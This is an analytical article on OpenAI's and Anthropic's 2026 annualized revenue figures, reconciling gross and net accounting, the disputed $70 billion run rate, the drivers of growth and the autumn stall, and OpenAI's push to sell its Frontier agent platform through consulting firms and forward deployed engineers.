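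The 16% is an average for 2025, and the partners' cut could have been higher by April 2026. But it is unlikely to have more than tripled, because that would have pushed the total adjustment far outside the range of 6% to 10% that Axios' source gave later in the year. The $8 billion was therefore more than three times too high as an estimate of the effect of gross counting alone, though part of it may have come from Dresser's other objections to Anthropic's figure.

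The conclusion also fails with the smaller adjustment. Anthropic's net run rate was about $27.7 billion, or $27 billion using the top of Axios' range, and both figures are higher than OpenAI's $24 billion or $25 billion. OpenAI would have been ahead on a net basis only if partners had kept more than a third of Anthropic's cloud sales.

### The other $8 billion

Three days before Axios reported on the memo, the news site Semafor had published a similar figure. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that the difference in accounting was worth up to $8 billion in annualized revenue, citing a person familiar with the numbers.

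Albergotti's $8 billion is what OpenAI would add to its run rate if it counted gross, while Dresser's $8 billion is what she thought Anthropic should subtract from its run rate. Applying both adjustments would raise OpenAI to $33 billion and cut Anthropic to $22 billion, but this would reverse the original inconsistency by counting OpenAI gross and Anthropic net.

Albergotti's figure is much easier to believe. OpenAI recorded 20 cents of every dollar that customers spent on its models through Azure, so gross counting would add the other 80 cents. An extra $8 billion would therefore imply Azure sales of about $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI was already recording $2 billion, or 8% of its $25 billion run rate. Since the source said "up to" $8 billion, the $10 billion, $2 billion and 8% are upper limits.

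The $8 billion figure fits a company that kept 20 cents on the dollar, but not one that kept 84. Someone at OpenAI may have calculated the effect of gross counting on OpenAI and then applied the same number to Anthropic. There is no direct evidence of this, and two estimates can both come to $8 billion by coincidence.

The two estimates make it possible to compare the companies in April 2026 on several consistent bases. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic because its figures start from the $30 billion it announced in early April, while OpenAI's start from its $25 billion at the end of February.

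| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As each company counted | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Both net | $25 billion | about $28 billion |
| Both gross | up to $33 billion | $30 billion |
| After every payment to partners, including OpenAI's 20% to Microsoft | about $20 billion | about $28 billion |

OpenAI's revenue is higher than Anthropic's only if both companies count sales gross. Albergotti made that comparison, and it supports the cautious conclusion that Anthropic hadn't quite overtaken OpenAI. Gross revenue is a reasonable measure of how much customers were spending on each company's models, but a poor measure of what the companies had available to pay for computers and staff, because 80 cents of each additional dollar went to Microsoft.

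The same applies to the March 4 report. OpenAI, by its own accounting, led Anthropic by $25 billion to $19 billion. If both had counted net, Anthropic's figure would have been about $17.5 billion and OpenAI's lead about $7.5 billion. If both had counted gross, the lead could have been as much as $14 billion. OpenAI was therefore ahead under either method in early March, but this was no longer true a month later.

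### What changed in April

Albergotti's figure was soon out of date. OpenAI and Microsoft updated their commercial agreement around April, and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Azure's sales of its models, according to a story in The Information that Dina summarized. A $100 sale by Azure, which had added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, no longer added any.

OpenAI thereby lost up to $2 billion of annualized revenue at once, without losing any of its own customers. This makes its growth in the spring look slower than it was. Recognized revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. Azure may have contributed up to $500 million of the first-quarter total. Excluding that amount, and assuming the payments had stopped by the start of April, the rest of the business grew by as much as 29%. The true figure is probably between 18% and 29%.

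The change also removed most of the old reason for adjusting OpenAI's figures. A company counts a sale gross when it is the principal in that sale. If Microsoft sells the service, sets the price and keeps all the money, OpenAI has no revenue from the sale to gross up. An analyst may still want to know how much customers spend on OpenAI's models through Azure, as a measure of the models' popularity.

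Reuters reported, in a story carried by KSL, that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't include revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI records nothing for those sales. Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI records only its share of "certain partner sales", which seems more likely, because a company that receives money for a sale has to record that money somewhere.

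The same test determines whether OpenAI should count its Amazon sales gross. If OpenAI sets the price there and is responsible for the service, it would be the principal and would have to record the full amount, as Anthropic does. A company can be an agent on one cloud and a principal on another. Dresser's memo described Amazon as a future "scaled distribution channel", so this treatment could become important for OpenAI's accounts.

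### $70 billion in September, $50 billion in October

The difference in accounting caused the most confusion in the autumn of 2026. Mills put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion on September 29 and reported that it had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. The Financial Times published a lower figure, about $50 billion, on October 8, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

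Within a day or so, five news organizations had published explanations of the missing $20 billion. The Axios account comes from Mills, the Reuters account from KSL, and the other three from Dina:

| Outlet | Explanation of the $70 billion | Who produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | A figure "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison | Unclear |
| Financial Times | An attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic | OpenAI's own investors |
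| CNN | None given | Not OpenAI |
| Reuters | Mainly an attempt at a direct comparison with Anthropic | OpenAI, which indicated the figure to investors at a separate event |
| The Information | An estimate based on a growth rate that Friar had given | One unnamed investor |

The Reuters and CNN reports disagree most plainly about OpenAI's role in the $70 billion figure. Reuters' source said the company had indicated it to investors, while CNN's source said it hadn't come from the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) matches Reuters' account, at least in its headline and summary. All these accounts rely on unnamed people, some of whom probably had an interest in who was blamed.

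The growth rate in The Information's account is the most useful figure for checking the others. According to Friar, the run rate had grown by 70% over the third quarter. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September would therefore imply about $29 billion at the end of June, while one of nearly $70 billion would imply about $41 billion.

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion fits the lower figure. That works out to an annual pace of about $27 billion in the middle of the quarter, so $29 billion by the end of June is about right. If the run rate had climbed steadily from $25 billion at the end of March to $41 billion at the end of June, second-quarter revenue would have been over $8 billion.

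Bloomberg and The Information had also reported that OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion as of mid-August, halfway through the quarter. Steady percentage growth from $29 billion to $50 billion would have put it at about $38 billion by then. A person with knowledge of the August figure later told The Information that it included the Azure revenue that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Somebody must have added it back, perhaps to keep the figure comparable with earlier ones. This may explain the difference, since including up to $2 billion for Azure would raise the $38 billion estimate to about $40 billion.

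This suggests a simple explanation for the $70 billion figure. Someone who heard that the run rate had grown 70% in the quarter could have added 70% to the widely reported $40 billion and got $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion", as Mills' story put it. But the $40 billion was a mid-August figure that already included about half of the quarter's growth, so the calculation would have counted that growth twice. Nobody has confirmed that the investor made this mistake, but it fits The Information's account very well and requires no unusual assumptions about OpenAI's sales.

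The explanation from Axios and the Financial Times is less convincing by itself. Gross counting would turn $50 billion into $70 billion only if OpenAI had left out $20 billion of sales, and in April it could have added at most $8 billion. Azure's sales of OpenAI models may have grown a lot by September, since Mills reported that OpenAI's revenue from businesses had more than doubled in the third quarter alone. But OpenAI was no longer receiving any money from those sales. An investor who added them all to OpenAI's revenue would not have been using Anthropic's method, because Anthropic counts sales for which it is the principal and keeps about 84% of the price.

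Sales through Amazon could have made up part of the difference, but they would have had to be very large to account for $20 billion. If Amazon took the same 16% that Anthropic pays its partners, and OpenAI left out only that share, OpenAI would need $125 billion a year in Amazon sales to omit $20 billion. If OpenAI left out the sales entirely, as Reuters' wording implies, it would need $20 billion a year in Amazon sales, which is still a lot for a partnership that was new in the spring.

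The accounts may be less contradictory than they look, because one could explain why an investor made the estimate and the other how. The investor might have wanted a figure to compare with Anthropic's, started from the $40 billion because it included Azure revenue, and then applied the 70% growth rate. If Friar gave that rate at the "separate event" that Reuters mentioned, one person could honestly say that OpenAI had indicated $70 billion and another that the figure didn't come from OpenAI.

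A mix-up with OpenAI's year-end forecast of $70 billion is also possible, since Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had given investors that forecast in talks over its latest funding round. However, none of the five accounts mentions this, and it wouldn't explain why the first report paired the $70 billion with growth of 70% since the start of the quarter, while the multiplication explains both figures.

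The $50 billion figure agrees with OpenAI's documents, its second-quarter revenue and the mid-August report. The $70 billion figure, whatever its origin, was not OpenAI's run rate by the company's own method of counting.

OpenAI could have cleared this up sooner. The $70 billion figure circulated for nine days while the company was raising money, and The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute it. The backers who received the documents had the lower number, but anyone who relied on the news would have thought OpenAI was selling 40% more than it was.

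## What drove OpenAI's revenue growth

OpenAI added $3.6 billion to its annualized revenue in January and February 2026 and another $25 billion by the end of September, after which growth stopped. Explanations tend to mix up three questions: which products the money came from, why customers spent more, and what kept OpenAI from selling even more.

Subscriptions brought in most of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, but API revenue probably grew faster. OpenAI said a shortage of computers had held back its sales in earlier years. By the autumn, the limit was customer demand.

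### Where the money came from in early 2026

Friar told CNBC in January that businesses brought in roughly 40% of OpenAI's revenue and that she expected their share to approach 50% by the end of the year, according to TechInformed. She gave shareholders the same starting split in August, saying, "We entered the year at 60-40," according to a person at the meeting, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

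A 60-40 split of $25 billion gives $15 billion from consumers and $10 billion from businesses. Anything finer is an estimate:

| Source of revenue | Annualized, end of February 2026 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer subscriptions | about $15 billion | 60% of the total |
| Business seats | perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion | 9 million users at an assumed $25 to $50 a month |
| API and other business sales | perhaps $5 billion to $7 billion | what remains of the 40% |
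| Advertising | under $0.1 billion | the pilot passed $0.1 billion only in March |

The two middle rows are rough estimates because large customers negotiate their own seat prices. They also depend on OpenAI counting API customers as businesses, which seems likely, though OpenAI hasn't said so explicitly. Some of the API revenue came through Microsoft. In *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts OpenAI's share of Azure sales at about $2.5 billion, or 10% of OpenAI's revenue, slightly above the $2 billion maximum implied by Semafor's reporting.

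Codex doesn't get a row because its revenue is spread over the first three.

### What is known about January and February

Three pieces of evidence date from the period itself.

OpenAI said on February 27 that January and February were on track to be its two biggest months ever for new subscribers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers it had added.

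OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January that the API business had added more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in the previous month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was growing by about $2 billion a month around then. If the estimates in the table are close, the API accounted for about a quarter of revenue and about half of the growth.

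Third, weekly Codex users more than tripled over the two months. OpenAI released a new version, GPT-5.3 Codex, in early February, and more than a million people had downloaded the desktop app by March 4, Fortune (2026) reported.

No source breaks down the $3.6 billion increase by product. A Plus subscription brings in $240 a year, so Plus alone would have needed 15 million new subscribers to account for the whole increase. That is a lot to add in two months to a base that ended February at a little over 50 million. If the API kept adding $1 billion a month, it accounts for $2 billion. The other $1.6 billion would then require fewer than 7 million new Plus subscribers, which is much more plausible, and even fewer if some chose Pro.

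The main evidence that Codex drove the growth came in May, when the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* described the quarter as "Boosted by Codex". But that quarter includes March, and according to OpenAI, Codex had passed 2 million weekly users by the end of that month. Up to the end of February, Codex had gained a little over a million users. They would have added about $260 million to annualized revenue if all of them had newly subscribed to Plus, or about $2.6 billion if all had newly subscribed to Pro. Many were surely paying for ChatGPT already, so the actual amount looks closer to the low end, although companies that paid for Codex by the token could have added more. Codex probably boosted the first quarter, but it was probably not the main reason OpenAI reached $25 billion.

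### Why customers spent more

In July 2025 OpenAI had $12 billion in annualized revenue and roughly 700 million weekly users, The Information reported. By the end of February 2026 it had $25 billion in annualized revenue and 900 million weekly users. Users rose by 29%, while annualized revenue per weekly user rose by about 60%, from $17 to $28. (If the July figure used a multiplier of 12 and the February figure 13, the increase per user was closer to 50%.) Most of the growth came from higher revenue per user, either because a larger share of users paid or because paying users spent more.

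Whether heavier use brings in more revenue depends on how the customer pays. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar wrote that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. A Plus subscriber who does that costs OpenAI more but still pays $20 a month, unless they hit a limit and upgrade. By contrast, a business that sends 50% more text through the API pays about 50% more.

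Sacra says that, for OpenAI as a whole, fixed-price subscriptions leave little room for existing customers to spend more, while coding agents use tokens heavily. An agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, run the tests, fail and try again, and a customer on usage-based pricing pays for every step. This fits Altman's API figure and may explain why OpenAI, with 900 million users, gave so much attention to a product with under 2 million.

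In January, though, Friar wrote after the World Economic Forum in Davos that most organizations were using very little of what AI could do (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). In February, when OpenAI recruited consulting firms to help sell its agents, it similarly said the limiting factor for businesses was "how agents are built and run in their organizations", not the intelligence of the models.

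### Did revenue follow computing capacity?

A week before the Davos post, Friar had given a different account of what limited sales. She called computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and argued that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks" how much of it the company has. She measured it in gigawatts, the electrical power that the computers can draw. The last column below divides her revenue figures by her compute figures:

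| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, and its revenue grew tenfold. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, concluded that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster with more computing power in those years.

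The close match between revenue and computing capacity is partly due to rounding. With The Information's revenue figures of $1.6 billion for late 2023 and $21.4 billion for the end of 2025, revenue per gigawatt rises from $8 billion to over $11 billion. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 is also rounded, and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. There are only three data points, and any two quantities that triple every year will track each other, whether or not one causes the other.

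A bigger problem is that the same figures would appear if rising sales led OpenAI to add capacity. Friar wrote in the same post that the company commits capital in stages "against real demand signals", and in July she listed revenue, API consumption and enterprise commitments among the evidence it uses to make those decisions. If OpenAI forecast its sales perfectly each year and ordered exactly enough computers to serve them, revenue would track capacity even though OpenAI had never lost a sale for lack of computers.

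Computing capacity probably matters too. When OpenAI runs short, it has to tighten usage limits, slow its service or hold products back. API customers don't pay for requests OpenAI can't serve, so a shortage reduces API revenue immediately. Subscription revenue responds more slowly, because subscribers with tighter limits pay the same this month but may cancel later, and free users have less reason to upgrade. OpenAI also uses some of its capacity to train the next model, which may sell better, but that can take a year or more to affect revenue.

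Friar says computing power leads to better models, which bring in customers, whose money pays for more computing power, so causation runs both ways. She also conceded that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. That is more believable than saying revenue "directly tracks" computing power, but it doesn't support the claim that more computers would have meant more sales, which is true only when customers want more than OpenAI can supply. Friar says this was the case from 2023 to 2025. She was in a position to know, but as finance chief of a company raising an enormous sum to buy computers, she also had a reason to make that case.

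By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was acting more like a company that needed customers. On July 30 it cut prices by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. To keep revenue from each model steady, it would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens and 25% more Terra tokens. A company that already sells everything it can produce has no reason to cut prices like this unless it can suddenly produce much more.

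Friar reported that engineering work had cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20% and, separately, raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Those savings could cover the price cut to Terra, but not the 80% cut to Luna. Luna may have been very profitable at the old price, or OpenAI may have had further savings that Friar didn't mention. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had room to serve more customers and thought the old price was keeping them away.

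These savings also make gigawatts a worse measure of capacity. In one benchmark analysis that Friar cited, changes to the software around GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score while cutting its output tokens to a sixth. If gains like that carry over to paid work, the same data center can finish many more tasks, but a customer who pays by the token also pays less for each task. Revenue then rises only if customers give the model enough extra work, which Friar expects them to do.

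### The run rate from July 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's reported annualized revenue over these sixteen months gives a chance to test the explanations, as long as one remembers that the figures aren't all counted the same way:

| Date | Annualized revenue | How it was counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | apparently $1 billion a month times 12 |
| End of December 2025 | $21.4 billion | probably four weeks times 13 |
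| End of February 2026 | $25 billion | four weeks times 13, including OpenAI's share of Azure sales |
| Mid-August 2026 | above $40 billion | included Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | OpenAI's figure for investors, probably without Azure |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | formula not disclosed |

The $70 billion reported in late September isn't in the table because it wasn't OpenAI's run rate by its own method.

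The February and August figures should be comparable because both include Azure, but the increase from August to September is probably larger than it looks. The increase from July to December 2025 may be slightly smaller than it looks because of the multiplier.

The Next Web described the $40 billion run rate as roughly double the level of a year earlier. That must be a mistake, because the run rate in the summer of 2025 was $12 billion or $13 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) correctly compares the $40 billion with the level at the end of 2025.

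Annualized revenue grew by about 12% a month in late 2025 and about 8% a month in January and February. Growth averaged 9% a month from February to mid-August, but it was slow in spring and fast in summer. The run rate was only about $29 billion at the end of June, then grew by about 19% a month through the end of September.

### The third-quarter surge

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. Most of the acceleration came from businesses. Revenue in July was 20% higher than in June, and revenue from business customers was 32% higher, according to The Next Web. If businesses made up a little under half of the total in June, consumer revenue must have grown by about 10% in July.

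By mid-August, Friar was telling shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than she had forecast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Another 金融界 article, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), cites Bloomberg as reporting that enterprise and consumer revenue each made up about half of the total.

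If enterprise revenue made up half of the $50 billion run rate in September, after doubling in three months, it would have grown from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. Consumer revenue would have risen from about $17 billion to $25 billion over the same period. So businesses supplied about 60% of the growth, or somewhat more if their share was already above half.

OpenAI's consumer business grew more than the headlines suggested. Mills reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. By that quarter, it had more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界. In February, it had a little over 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million business users. If the 100 million figure covers both groups, paying users grew by up to 70% while the run rate doubled.

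Advertising contributed little to the growth. OpenAI's run rate rose by more than $20 billion over the quarter, while ads reached an annualized $2 billion only later in the autumn. Even if ads had gone from nothing to $2 billion by the end of September, they would have accounted for less than a tenth of the increase. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, wrote that the increased revenue "came by betraying a core promise", because OpenAI had started showing ads, which Altman once called a last resort. That reversal is open to criticism, but it didn't produce the surge.

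The reports broadly agree on why customers spent more. Bloomberg attributes the increase to better-selling models, sharp price cuts and a harder push to sell agents, according to the summary in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits recent models and enterprise products. These models are probably GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, because The Information filed its story under "GPT 5.6" and "Astra". According to 金融界, The Information also reported that demand for OpenAI's recent models, including its image models, raised API revenue.

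The price cuts can't explain July's 20% growth, because OpenAI didn't cut the prices of Luna and Terra until July 30. They may have helped sustain growth in August and September, and Friar's comments suggest why OpenAI might have needed them. She told shareholders that enterprise customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing" to watching "cost per unit of intelligence". In other words, companies had stopped letting employees run up AI bills without showing what the spending achieved.

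The surge doesn't fit well with the idea that revenue directly tracks computing capacity. If OpenAI's capacity was still tripling every year, it grew by about 32% in the quarter, less than half as fast as the run rate. Capacity could have jumped that quarter, but Friar wrote that infrastructure has to be planned years ahead. More likely, OpenAI entered the summer with computers it wasn't fully using, or got much more work out of the ones it had.

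### The autumn stall

OpenAI's run rate was about the same at the end of November as at the end of September. The company missed its forecast, which works out to about $62.5 billion, by roughly 20%.

The forecast was not unusually ambitious for OpenAI. Growth of 12% a month would have taken the run rate from $50 billion in September to just under $63 billion in November and $70 billion in December, which matches the year-end forecast that Bloomberg reported. So OpenAI expected growth to slow from about 19% a month to 12%, but growth stopped altogether.

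The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2. Its reception was mixed. Forlini reported that one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was impressed by how well OpenAI's feature for operating a computer worked.

But most of the shortfall must have built up before GPT-6.2 came out, even with the billing mistake that gave users a discount on it. OpenAI introduced the model on November 17, seven weeks into a stall of less than nine. If the November run rate came from the last four weeks of the month, the model was on sale for only about half of that time. If OpenAI had been exactly on target until the launch, at a pace of $62.5 billion a year, the pace would have had to fall 40% overnight, to about $37.5 billion, to bring the four-week figure down to $50 billion. Nobody has reported such a drop.

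GPT-6.2 can't explain the slowdown in October. But OpenAI may have counted on it to restart growth late in the quarter, and a better launch might have made up some of the shortfall.

Some of the competition that Forlini mentions came too late as well. Google's Neon model arrived in late November, and Amazon's Ergo in December.

A more convincing explanation is that customers had finished a round of spending increases. After the third quarter, neither individuals nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had expected, according to the Journal report as summarized by 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. In the summer, businesses could switch work to newer models and hand jobs to agents for the first time. A company makes that change once, and any further increase in its spending has to come from finding more work for the agents. If it is also checking its cost per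 task by then, its bill may stay flat even as it gets more done. This is partly guesswork, and two months is a short time, but it would explain why growth stopped before GPT-6.2 appeared.

A shortage of computers is a poor explanation. None of the accounts mentions one, and a company that was turning customers away would be unlikely to complain that they spent too little. At Friar's 2025 ratio of revenue to computing capacity, a $50 billion run rate would require about 4.8 gigawatts. If OpenAI kept adding capacity during the autumn, as seems likely, its revenue per gigawatt fell.

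OpenAI responded that it was still at an early stage and had other businesses coming. "Our advertising business is scaling rapidly," a spokesman told the Journal in a statement quoted by Landymore, which also mentioned "significant new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity". OpenAI sells cybersecurity products under a program called Daybreak. It told the Journal that it was preparing a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity and would expand ads in ChatGPT. It also told Fortune that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter.

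The enterprise figure is accurate but covers the quarter before the stall. Advertising is growing fast, from nothing in January to an annualized $2 billion before the holidays (the $3 billion that OpenAI now cites comes from the Cyber Monday spike). But $2 billion is only 4% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company fell $12.5 billion short of its forecast. Advertising would have had to be about seven times as large to close that gap by itself. OpenAI gave no revenue figure for its cybersecurity products.

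## Selling to businesses through consulting firms

In February 2026 OpenAI recruited four large consulting firms to help it sell AI agents to big companies. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with several steps, such as looking up an order, checking the returns policy and issuing a refund. Later that year OpenAI signed up more partners and set up a consulting business of its own.

The partnerships began too late to significantly affect the $25 billion figure. They may have helped OpenAI's business sales in the second half of the year, but there is little public evidence of that.

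### Trials that never reached daily use

By early 2026, many companies had tried AI agents without making them part of daily work. On February 5, OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents. It said the models were already intelligent enough and that the way companies built and ran agents was holding back adoption.

OpenAI argued that a company's information usually sits in many separate systems, and that an agent with access to only one of them lacks the information to do the job well. Adding more such agents can make things worse. Employees also had to learn how to turn a trial into routine work while the products kept changing. OpenAI alone was releasing something new about every three days.

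In a trial, someone can get a good reply from a customer complaints agent by pasting in a complaint and the returns policy. In daily use, the agent has to find the customer's record, check the current policy, file an update and pass the case to a person when necessary. Somebody has to connect it to the company's systems, decide what it may do without approval and change the jobs of the people who used to handle the complaints.

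This explanation suits a company that sells models, since it implies that the models are already good enough, but there is some evidence for it. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months building a tool to analyze credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*. So design can matter a lot, but the tool was still wrong a fifth of the time, and a better model might help with that. BBVA has also invested in OpenAI's consulting business, so it is not a neutral source.

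### What Frontier does

Frontier connects agents to a company's data stores, customer records, support tickets and internal applications, so that they all work from the same information. The agents can open files, run code, use other software and keep memories of earlier work. They can run on the customer's own computers, in its cloud or on OpenAI's systems.

A customer can use OpenAI's agents, build its own or bring in another vendor's. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Frontier as a single place to manage agents whatever models they run on. So a company could, in principle, use Frontier to manage an agent that runs on Claude, and Anthropic would get the model revenue.

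Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's login, and the company decides what that identity can access. For example, the company could let the complaints agent read orders and issue refunds but block its access to payroll. On a later product page, OpenAI says customers can also limit an agent's access to what each task requires and inspect logs of what it did.

Frontier also has tools that evaluate agents on real work and show both managers and agents what is and isn't working. OpenAI hasn't explained much about how the scoring works. For the complaints agent, a sensible test would compare its refunds with those experienced staff would have approved, and the company using the agent would have to supply those examples.

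Frontier's first customers included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. Dozens of others, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had tried the approach in pilots. At launch, OpenAI offered Frontier only to a limited set of customers and did not disclose its terms. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) presented Frontier as part of a bigger push into business services while competitors were gaining ground.

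At least one early customer, HP, was extending Frontier to customer service, software development and internal operations by the end of June, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *HP Deploys OpenAI Frontier Enterprise AI Platform Across Global Operations*.

### The four firms

On February 23 OpenAI announced partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini, which it called Frontier Alliances. The roles below come from OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026):

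| Firm | Main role |
| --- | --- |
| McKinsey | Helps executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganize work around them; its AI arm, QuantumBlack, supplies technical staff |
| BCG | Ties the use of agents to the client's strategy and gets staff to adopt them; its technology unit, BCG X, also builds systems |
| Accenture | Plans the project, modernizes the client's data systems, installs the agents and can keep running them |
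| Capgemini | Builds Frontier into the client's cloud, data and applications, and sets up procedures for running agents |

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, distinguishes the strategy firms, McKinsey and BCG, from Accenture and Capgemini, which get into "the messy business" of connecting Frontier to a client's existing systems. Their work overlaps, since the strategy firms have technical units and Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy.

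Each firm agreed to set up a dedicated group and train teams that OpenAI would certify. In return, OpenAI promised technical help, information about upcoming products and access to its product and research staff. A certified consultant therefore knows the client's industry and has some training in OpenAI's tools.

According to TechInformed, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told CNBC that the company had turned to consulting firms because they already had deep relationships with the businesses it wanted to reach.

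Those relationships also create conflicts. The same firms help Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow sell and install business software, and Kahn pointed out that Frontier could replace some of it. A consultant who recommends Frontier to a client may be undermining another of the firm's partners.

OpenAI called the partnerships "multi-year" but did not say how long they would last. It published no financial terms and did not say whether the firms would earn a commission, whether they had promised to sell a certain amount or how many consultants they would train. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with major consulting firms to push Frontier agent platform* noted that details of the platform were scarce too.

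### Forward deployed engineers

OpenAI also sends its own staff to customers. A forward deployed engineer is a software engineer who works inside a customer's organization and builds a system with the people who will use it. The data software company Palantir shaped the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025).

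OpenAI's forward deployed engineering team began in 2025 with two people and had grown to about 140 by August 2026, according to Ojstersek (2026), who interviewed the team's head, Colin Jarvis, for *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role*. New engineers can expect to spend about half their time at the customer's site. According to 赵, one to five engineers usually work with a customer, for a few months to several years.

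Jarvis described a project in Japan to move a customer's old applications to newer technology. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what must not go wrong, the next writing tests based on the answers, and another writing the new code.

During the Japanese project, a model kept making simple mistakes. The engineers pass such problems to OpenAI's researchers as specific requests, such as more training data on translating COBOL, an old programming language, into Java. This feedback is useful to OpenAI, but it weakens the company's claim that the intelligence of its models isn't what holds customers back, since the model was at least part of the problem in that project.

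The engineers are supposed to make themselves unnecessary. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* lists use of the finished system and measurable effects on the customer's work as signs of success. This gives the engineers a different incentive from consultants who bill for their time, though a consulting firm that wants repeat business also has reason to finish the job.

140 engineers working in teams of one to five can serve 28 to 140 customers at a time. OpenAI says more than a million businesses use its products, so it needs other firms to do most of this work, even if only large customers want it.

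### An illustration: from strategy to a running system

Suppose an insurer wants AI agents to process routine claims, and pays OpenAI by the token and the consulting firms separately. The insurer and all the amounts are invented because OpenAI has not published its terms.

A strategy firm first interviews managers, studies how claims move through the company and recommends starting with claims for simple car repairs. An integration firm then connects Frontier to the company's claims records, policy documents and payment system. Forward deployed engineers help design the agents and test them on old claims. Next, the agents handle a tenth of new claims while employees check every decision. If that goes well, the agents take over the rest.

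| Stage | Weeks | Consulting fees for the stage | Paid to OpenAI every four weeks | Added to OpenAI's annualized revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing where to start | 1–8 | $1 million | nothing | nothing |
| Building and testing | 9–24 | $4 million | $20,000 | $260,000 |
| Trial on a tenth of claims | 25–36 | $1 million | $50,000 | $650,000 |
| All routine claims | from 37 | little | $500,000 | $6.5 million |

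After 36 weeks, the consulting firms have earned $6 million and OpenAI $230,000. OpenAI gets most of its revenue only once the agents are doing the work every day, but the insurer keeps paying from then on. If the project fails in the trial, the consulting firms have still earned their $6 million.

Some of OpenAI's revenue could start sooner. If the strategy firm first recommends buying 1,000 ChatGPT seats at $50 each per month, OpenAI immediately starts earning $50,000 a month. OpenAI might also charge for Frontier or for its engineers' time. But a partnership to redesign how companies work will usually take many months to add to OpenAI's sales.

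### Too late for the $25 billion

The alliances had little time to contribute to the $25 billion figure. It leaked nine days after OpenAI announced them, but it covered revenue only up to the end of February, which was six days away, counting the day of the announcement.

The alliances clearly didn't add even $1 billion to annualized revenue in the four-week period. That would have required an extra $77 million in revenue, or about $13 million a day over six days. OpenAI's total revenue was then about $69 million a day, so sales would have had to rise by nearly a fifth immediately after the announcement, through teams that the consulting firms had yet to train.

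Earlier work with the same firms may have contributed a little to the $25 billion. BCG's chief executive called the deal an "expanded partnership", and Accenture had already begun giving ChatGPT to tens of thousands of its own employees. But 50,000 seats at $50 a month would bring in only $30 million a year, or about 0.1% of that total, and OpenAI would have had that revenue without the alliances.

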